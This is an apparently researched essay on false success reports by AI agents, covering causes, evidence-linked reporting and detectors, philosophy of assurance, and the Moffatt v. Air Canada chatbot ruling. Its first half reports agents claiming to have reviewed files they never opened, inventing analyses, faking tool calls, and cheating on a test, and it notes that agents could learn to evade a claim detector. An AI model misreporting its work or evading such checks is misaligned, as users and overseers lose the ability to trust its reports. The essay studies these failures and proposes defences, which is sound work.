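One explanation for false reports by AI agents is that training rewards them for appearing to succeed. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a convincing report of complete work, half a point for an honest report of partial work, and nothing for a false claim that it detects. An agent that has done only part of the work then scores higher on average by claiming to have finished if the grader detects fewer than half of such claims. A grader that sees only the final report will probably detect far fewer than half.

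There is some direct evidence that AI systems can learn to claim success when graders reward it. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's conclusion that its model o3 made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues describe a program, trained to simulate software environments, that learned to insert assurances of success into its output. AI judges gave it higher scores, but its predictions were no more accurate.

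OpenAI tried to correct o3 by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled users in 94% of their incomplete reviews. Learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach a model to admit that it skipped part of a possible one. The result could also mean that rewards are only part of the cause.

A second explanation is that agents draw too much from partial checks. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent repaired a plugin that had been hanging on startup. It tested the plugin by itself, with a stand-in for the real application, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent reported that the plugin "should start normally". The user tried it, and it hung again. Of the 339 claims, 56 relied on this kind of inference, in which a real edit or a narrow test stood in for a result that nobody had checked. (The word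 "should" was a hedge, but the report went on to assure the user that the plugin would start without hanging.)

An agent that reasons like this may simply be mistaken. But partial checks can't explain why an agent would claim to have read a file it never opened. Losing track of a few files could explain it, but that wasn't the usual cause, because false claims weren't concentrated in reviews that were nearly complete. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

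Some false claims also contradict the model's own reasoning. While reviewing Opus 5's training, Anthropic found a case in which the model was asked which cube a flat pattern would fold into. In its private reasoning, the model guessed B because the puzzle looked familiar. Its answer to the user described how the diagonals had to line up along the folded edges, an analysis it had never done. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and found signs that an early version of Opus 5 represented some invented facts as invented while it was producing them. The researchers looked mostly at transcripts that monitors had already flagged, so these findings don't show how common such cases are.

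A third possible explanation is that the main agent repeats its subagents' claims without checking them. Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of delegation in 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models. They instructed the agents either to use subagents for substantial parts of the review or to do everything themselves. Agents with subagents more often touched every file. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, misleading reports were more common with subagents for the Claude models and stayed close to 100% for the GPT models.

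Passing on subagents' claims can't be the main cause, because agents that worked alone also misled users. Delegation may still make the problem worse for the Claude models. But using subagents changed which reviews were left incomplete, so the incomplete reviews with and without subagents may not be comparable. Researchers could settle this by checking the logs for whether a subagent made each false claim first.

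Researchers often can't identify the cause from logs alone. Tang and colleagues couldn't determine it for about half of the inaccurate self-reports. A training experiment would better test whether rewards for apparent success cause overclaiming. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a grader that sees only the final report and the other with a grader that also sees the full log. If such rewards cause overclaiming, the second copy should overclaim less, even on tasks where both copies do equally good work.

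### Tying reports to evidence

Yang and colleagues recommend that each important claim identify the version of the work it concerns, the conditions of the check and the record that supports it. In one of their cases, an agent ran a code checker but kept only the summary lines of its output. The summary listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and the agent reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. If the agent had quoted the summary beside its claim, an informed reader could have seen that the summary showed only that the check had run.

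Evidence can also be real but irrelevant. Another agent reported that a website was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that had tested the previous version. A link to that check would have made the report look more trustworthy to readers who didn't compare the version numbers.

The record also has to come from software that the agent can't alter. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident in which agents hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated and found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Even a genuine log may be too long to read, so Mittal and colleagues suggest showing users screenshots or short replays of what the agent did.

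Another AI model can help check agents' reports. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the log of the preceding work, and tested it on 2,356 claims. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model without special instructions found 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

These results imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful before screening, and about one in thirty among those that the detector passed. Suppose a user can check a claim in five minutes and always tell whether it is false. Checking an unscreened claim is then worthwhile if believing a false one would waste more than about 25 minutes of the user's time. For a claim that has passed the detector, the threshold is about 150 minutes. Users could therefore save their own checks for the claims that matter most.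 The benefit might not last if companies also used the detector in training. Yang and colleagues warn that agents could then learn to write false claims that it misses.

### Independent tests and lists of unchecked work

A log can show that an agent ran 225 tests, but an independent test can show whether the user got the intended result. In the pull-request case, the user could check this by looking at the pull request, which took a moment and required no knowledge of the code. An agent's own tests are weaker evidence because they can share its blind spots, as Philipp found with AI-written security software. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, a database change passed two tests even though the code skipped tables that were already in a certain state, because neither test included such a table.

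Testing an agent's work can't show whether its report about that work is accurate. An agent may fix a bug but describe the fix incorrectly, which will mislead whoever works on the code next. Yang and colleagues therefore want evaluators to score the report separately from the work.

The simplest remedy is to have the agent list what it didn't check, though that list could easily be incomplete. With a complete list, users would know where to look, even if the work was no better. The agents in Smyth and colleagues' experiment had instructions to explain the scope of their reviews, but four out of five reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

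For some tasks, ordinary software could produce the list instead. If the user names 40 files and the log shows that the agent opened 37, a program can print the names of the other three without relying on the agent's honesty. This works only if someone can specify in advance what a complete job includes. No program could have listed every condition under which the repaired plugin might hang. In that case, the agent would have had to say that it had tested the plugin only with a stand-in and had not checked startup in the real application.

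Agents could also overdo the caveats. An agent that marks everything as unverified will never overclaim, but users learn as little from it as from a display that shows 80% for every task. Yang and colleagues suggest testing for this by writing three reports on the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. A good scoring method would give all three the same credit for the work, but give the accurate one the best score for reporting.

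Yang and colleagues leave open whether better reports would change what people do. Researchers could test this by giving users the same work with either an ordinary report or an evidence-linked one, then counting how often they accept false claims and how often they needlessly recheck true ones. Length could be a problem, since a user too tired to read a chatbot's full answer is unlikely to follow a link for every claim. Putting the unchecked items first would at least show that user the part most likely to need attention.

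## Can a machine give its word?

Most philosophical accounts imply that a machine can't give its word, even if it displays the words "I promise", because giving one's word means becoming answerable for it. If a coding agent falsely reports that it has reviewed every file, the agent has nothing to lose. The company that supplies it does, so the agent's assurance may still count as the company's word. The value of that assurance depends on what a person's word adds to the evidence.

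### What a speaker takes on

Philosophers who defend the assurance view of testimony hold that a speaker's word is a special kind of reason to believe something. Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) argues that people who tell us something openly assume responsibility for its truth, which gives us a reason to believe it. An assurance has to be given deliberately, unlike ordinary evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a fingerprint, which shows that someone was in a shop whether or not they meant to leave it.

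Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes telling as an invitation. On his definition, a speaker sincerely tells a listener something if the listener recognizes that the speaker, in asserting it, intends this very recognition to give the listener access to a reason to believe it. Suppose a woman sees a man looking around for a clock and tells him it's noon. She intends him to have a reason to believe her simply because he understands that she is telling him. He can decline the invitation, but he slights her if he does, unless he doubts something other than her, such as her watch. If he accepts and she turns out to have had no grounds for what she said, he can complain that she misled him. A user who double-checks a chatbot's answer slights nobody, which suggests that the answer isn't an invitation of this kind.

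Speakers can also decline the responsibility. Someone may correct a friend on a point of ancient philosophy, add "don't take my word for it", and name the book to look in. The speaker still asserts the claim, but sends the friend to the evidence. In Hinchman's other, less honourable example, Stephen wants Anna to see that she was cruel to her mother, but he knows that an accusation would start a row. So he muses aloud, as if to himself, that some of the remarks seemed a bit cruel. Anna gets the message but has no standing to make him justify it.

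Nickel's *Assurance views of testimony* discusses a right you gain when someone tells you something, which philosophers call passing the buck. If someone challenges a belief you took from a friend, you can refer them to the friend. Some assertions don't give anyone this right. For example, a student answering an exam question may be very confident, but isn't offering the answer for the examiner to rely on.

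### Does being told make a belief any safer?

Jennifer Lackey's objection to the assurance view uses an eavesdropper. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn secretly overhears. You and Evelyn know the same things about your friend and are equally good at judging what people say. Your friend gave an assurance only to you, yet your belief seems no better supported than hers. If your friend is unreliable, the assurance doesn't help you, and if your friend is reliable, Evelyn benefits just as much.

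Hinchman accepts part of this. He says that trusting a speaker gives no warrant for belief if the speaker is untrustworthy on the subject, or if there is evidence of this that the listener ought to have. He denies only that listeners need positive evidence of reliability before trusting. He compares this to memory, since people can reasonably believe they had cereal for breakfast without first checking that their memory works, as long as it does work. *The epistemology of testimonal trust* states that an unreliable speaker and a trusting listener could then create a reason for belief out of nothing, unless the speaker has to be reliable, in which case it's unclear what trust contributes.

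One answer in Nickel's survey is that answerability makes speakers careful. People who expect to have to defend their statements try to make only ones they can defend, and listeners who know this have some extra reason to believe them. Another, from Hinchman's later work, is that a good speaker fits an assurance to the listener's needs. Suppose Henrik wonders whether some leftovers are safe to eat. If he could read Serena's mind with a brain scanner, he would learn that they meet her standards, but his may be stricter because he has just had food poisoning. If Serena knows this and assures him that the leftovers are fine, she vouches that they meet his standards.

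Much like the brain scanner, a machine's confidence display shows an internal estimate and leaves users to work out whether it is good enough for them. Designers can do better without solving any philosophical problem. They can build a machine that recommends delegating a task only when its chance of success is high enough, given what success and failure are worth to the user. Carefulness is harder to transfer to machines because they don't worry about having to defend themselves, though their makers may.

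Lackey's objection seems right about belief, but an assurance can also change how much someone stands to lose by acting on a belief. Suppose two services each give correct answers 95% of the time, and a wrong answer costs the user $100. One service reimburses the loss and the other doesn't. The evidence for any given answer is equally strong, but errors cost the user nothing with the first service and an average of $5 per answer with the second. A customer therefore has a better reason to rely on the first service, but no better reason to believe its answers. An eavesdropper whom the guarantee doesn't cover has only the evidence as a reason to rely on an answer.

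### Betrayal and disappointment

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in 1986. On her account, trusting people means depending on their good will, while we can rely on people merely because of their habits or fears. Letting someone down is a betrayal, rather than just a disappointment, only if they trusted you. If a neighbour's car wakes you every morning and you oversleep on the day the neighbour takes the bus, you have no grounds for resentment unless the neighbour had promised to knock.

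Baier's idea of trust is narrower than the one psychologists measure. People are willing to depend on machines, but philosophers disagree about whether people can also trust them in Baier's sense.

Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that machines can't give their word. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, the most common definitions of trust require the trusted party to have emotions or be responsible for its actions. AI systems have no emotions and bear no responsibility, he argues, so they are not things anyone can trust, and people who think otherwise are treating them as human. Ryan focuses on narrow AI, systems built for limited tasks, but an agent that can do many kinds of work isn't obviously more responsible for the results.

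Some philosophers reply that trust in technology is a different but legitimate attitude. Nickel, Franssen and Kroes concluded in 2010 that any workable idea of trustworthy technology would have to differ considerably from trust between people. *Keep Trusting* offers a framework for applying the word "trustworthy" to AI that considers the values involved in a system's design and use. Simion and Kelp derive an artefact's obligations from its function. On their view, a smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire has failed to do what it ought to do, which explains why people hold machines to standards as well as predicting their behaviour. But a family whose alarm failed would be angry at the manufacturer, so the attitude still differs from trust in the respect that matters to Baier.

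Another reply is that trust in a machine is trust in the people behind it. A patient who takes a pill trusts the manufacturer and the regulator, not the pill. This account works well when identifiable people have made commitments about the product, but badly when a small firm builds its website on a downloaded model that a stranger has modified, because the user may not know who, if anyone, has vouched for the model.

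Dorsch and Deroy (2024) think machines don't need to be trustworthy. Their main example is a program that helps child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate. It gives each case a risk score of up to 20. They argue that even a program with a conscience would not help staff tell accurate scores from inaccurate ones, and that staff would benefit more from a second figure showing how reliable the score is, with an explanation.

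Dorsch and Deroy do see a role for trust where there is no track record. You might let your partner cut your hair for the first time, knowing that they will be careful because they care how you would feel. Dorsch and Deroy say that this gap doesn't arise for programs trained on data with known answers, since developers can measure how reliable those programs are. The restriction to such programs is important, because an AI agent often takes on a job that nobody has tested it on. Of the measures they suggest, the probabilities that some models calculate for each case are more useful here than the F1 score. They equate the F1 score with a model's confidence, but it summarizes a classifier's results over a whole set of test cases, so it would put the same figure beside every family, like the display that reads 80% for every task.

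### Can a machine even make an assertion?

Giving an assurance normally involves asserting something, and philosophers disagree about whether machines can do that either. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements:

- The system's outputs must have the function of describing how things are.
- Those who interact with the system must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with rules.

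They argue that a language model fails the first requirement if it has only learned to continue text. Further training for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, but the model still fails the second requirement. One could object that developers already penalize models for false answers during training. However, that penalty doesn't come from the user whom the model has misled, and training is usually over before that user encounters the model.

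Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further, arguing that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. Yet people learn train times and drug interactions from chatbots every day. Mallory, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, tries to reconcile these points by treating conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe that can still be a good guide to the real world. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) rejects this solution and classes chatbots as "proto-assertors", comparable to children still learning what it is to assert something.

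Hinchman's definition of telling requires listeners to understand a speaker's intentions about their own beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, children generally can't do this until they are five or six, but they learn plenty from their parents before then. If so, people can gain knowledge from speech without the full exchange that the assurance view describes. In a rival theory, testimonial reliabilism, the standard is whether the processes that produce and interpret a statement are reliable, and a machine could meet it without asserting anything.

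A promise requires more of the speaker than an assertion does. Moran, quoted by Lawlor, says that even telling must be "freely undertaken" by the speaker. A promiser must also still be around when the promise falls due. A chatbot that says it will check something tomorrow may keep no memory of the conversation, and its owner may replace the model overnight. *Chatbot Apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) considers the charge that chatbot apologies are simply "bullshit", and argues that an apology requires one kind of agency to perform and another, moral kind to matter. A promise seems to need both kinds of agency too.

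Butlin and Viebahn also discuss proxy assertion, in which a machine's output counts as the assertion of a person who uses it to speak. A company might assert things through its chatbot much as it does through a printed brochure. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* objects that the commitments people make in speech are directed from one speaker to another, so making the owner responsible doesn't fully close the responsibility gap. The owner of a busy chatbot never spoke to the customer and may not know what it told them. A brochure is different because somebody at the company presumably read it before printing it.

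### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to another page of the website, which said the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt booked two full-price flights and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the refund. A representative later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words".

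The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, treats this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that:

1. Air Canada owed them a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. They reasonably relied on the statement.
5. They lost money as a result.

The tribunal found for Moffatt on every point. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The wording is his description of what the argument implied, though people often attribute the idea to the airline. He called the argument remarkable and held that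 Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust the linked page more than the chatbot and should not have to check one part of a website against another. In Hinchman's terms, providing a link does not amount to saying "don't take my word for it".

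The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02. (The damages appear to be $20 too low. The two tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, which comes to $1,640.36 and not $1,630.36 as the decision states, and the tribunal also added up one of the reduced fares as $10 more than its parts.)

The decision has limited authority. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as an incremental step from earlier law on people's liability for automated tools they had programmed in advance. Tech Policy Press' *AI Companies Should Be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* reads the case as treating chatbots like agents of the company. But Rivers called the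 chatbot "just a part of Air Canada's website", so he did not need to decide whether it could act or speak for anyone.

This is the most useful feature of the case for the philosophical dispute, because it means Moffatt could hold Air Canada responsible even if the chatbot had asserted nothing and nobody at the airline had seen its answer. The remedy was still weaker than the one a promise would have given. Negligence depends on a failure to take reasonable care, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have escaped liability for the same false answer, though the customer would have lost just as much. If it had promised to honour the chatbot's answers, it would have had to pay however carefully it had tested them.

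A company may also be able to avoid responsibility for its chatbot's answers because a customer's reliance on them must be reasonable. A notice beside each answer saying that the chatbot makes mistakes and customers must confirm everything could make that reliance less reasonable. A company that uses such notices while designing its chatbot to sound authoritative is behaving rather like Stephen, who wanted Anna to believe him without having to answer for what he said.

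### "I promise", "I am confident" or "90 of 100 trials"?

A system should say "I promise" only if somebody has agreed to be bound by the promise, and it should name them. "Air Canada will honour this answer if you apply within 90 days" is a commitment that a customer can enforce, or at least complain about. "I promise you can get a refund" sounds stronger but doesn't identify who owes what. In the evacuation experiments described earlier, a robot's promise to do better could restore trust even though nothing about the robot had improved, so designers can't assume that users will discount an empty promise.

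"I am confident" is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes plain assertions from guarded ones such as "I am pretty sure", which express something short of full belief. A person who guards a statement usually accepts less responsibility for it. A machine's stated confidence could be a guarded assertion or simply an instrument reading. Designers would do better to present it as a reading, because users can test it as one by checking how often such statements come true. "Estimated chance of success: 80%" gives the same information without suggesting that a speaker vouches for it.

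The statement "this succeeded in 90 of 100 trials" comes closest to "don't take my word for it" because it gives users evidence they can weigh for themselves. They can estimate, for example, that the true success rate is probably between about 83% and 94% if the trials were a fair sample. But they still have to take someone's word that the count is accurate and that the trials resembled their own case. As with an AI agent's other reports, the count should come from a record the agent can't alter. The statement should also name whoever ran the trials, so that users know whose word they are taking.

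A track record also leaves the decision to the user. A convoy supervisor has training and alternatives, and may want this information. For consumers, a company's commitment to honour its chatbot's answers is more useful than a track record. A bereaved passenger who learned that a chatbot's answers about refunds were right in 90 of 100 tests would still have to look up the policy, and the tribunal held that customers should not have to do that.

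Such a commitment can also be evidence that a company's chatbot is accurate. If each wrong answer costs the company about $650, guaranteeing its answers costs about $65 per answer when 10% are wrong, but only 65 cents when one in a thousand is wrong. A company with an accurate chatbot can therefore afford a guarantee that would ruin a careless competitor. But the guarantee is evidence of accuracy only if customers claim what they are owed. Moffatt pursued Air Canada for 15 months, and few customers would do the same for $650. If one in fifty did, the careless company's cost would fall from $65 to $1.30 per answer, and it might well offer the guarantee too.
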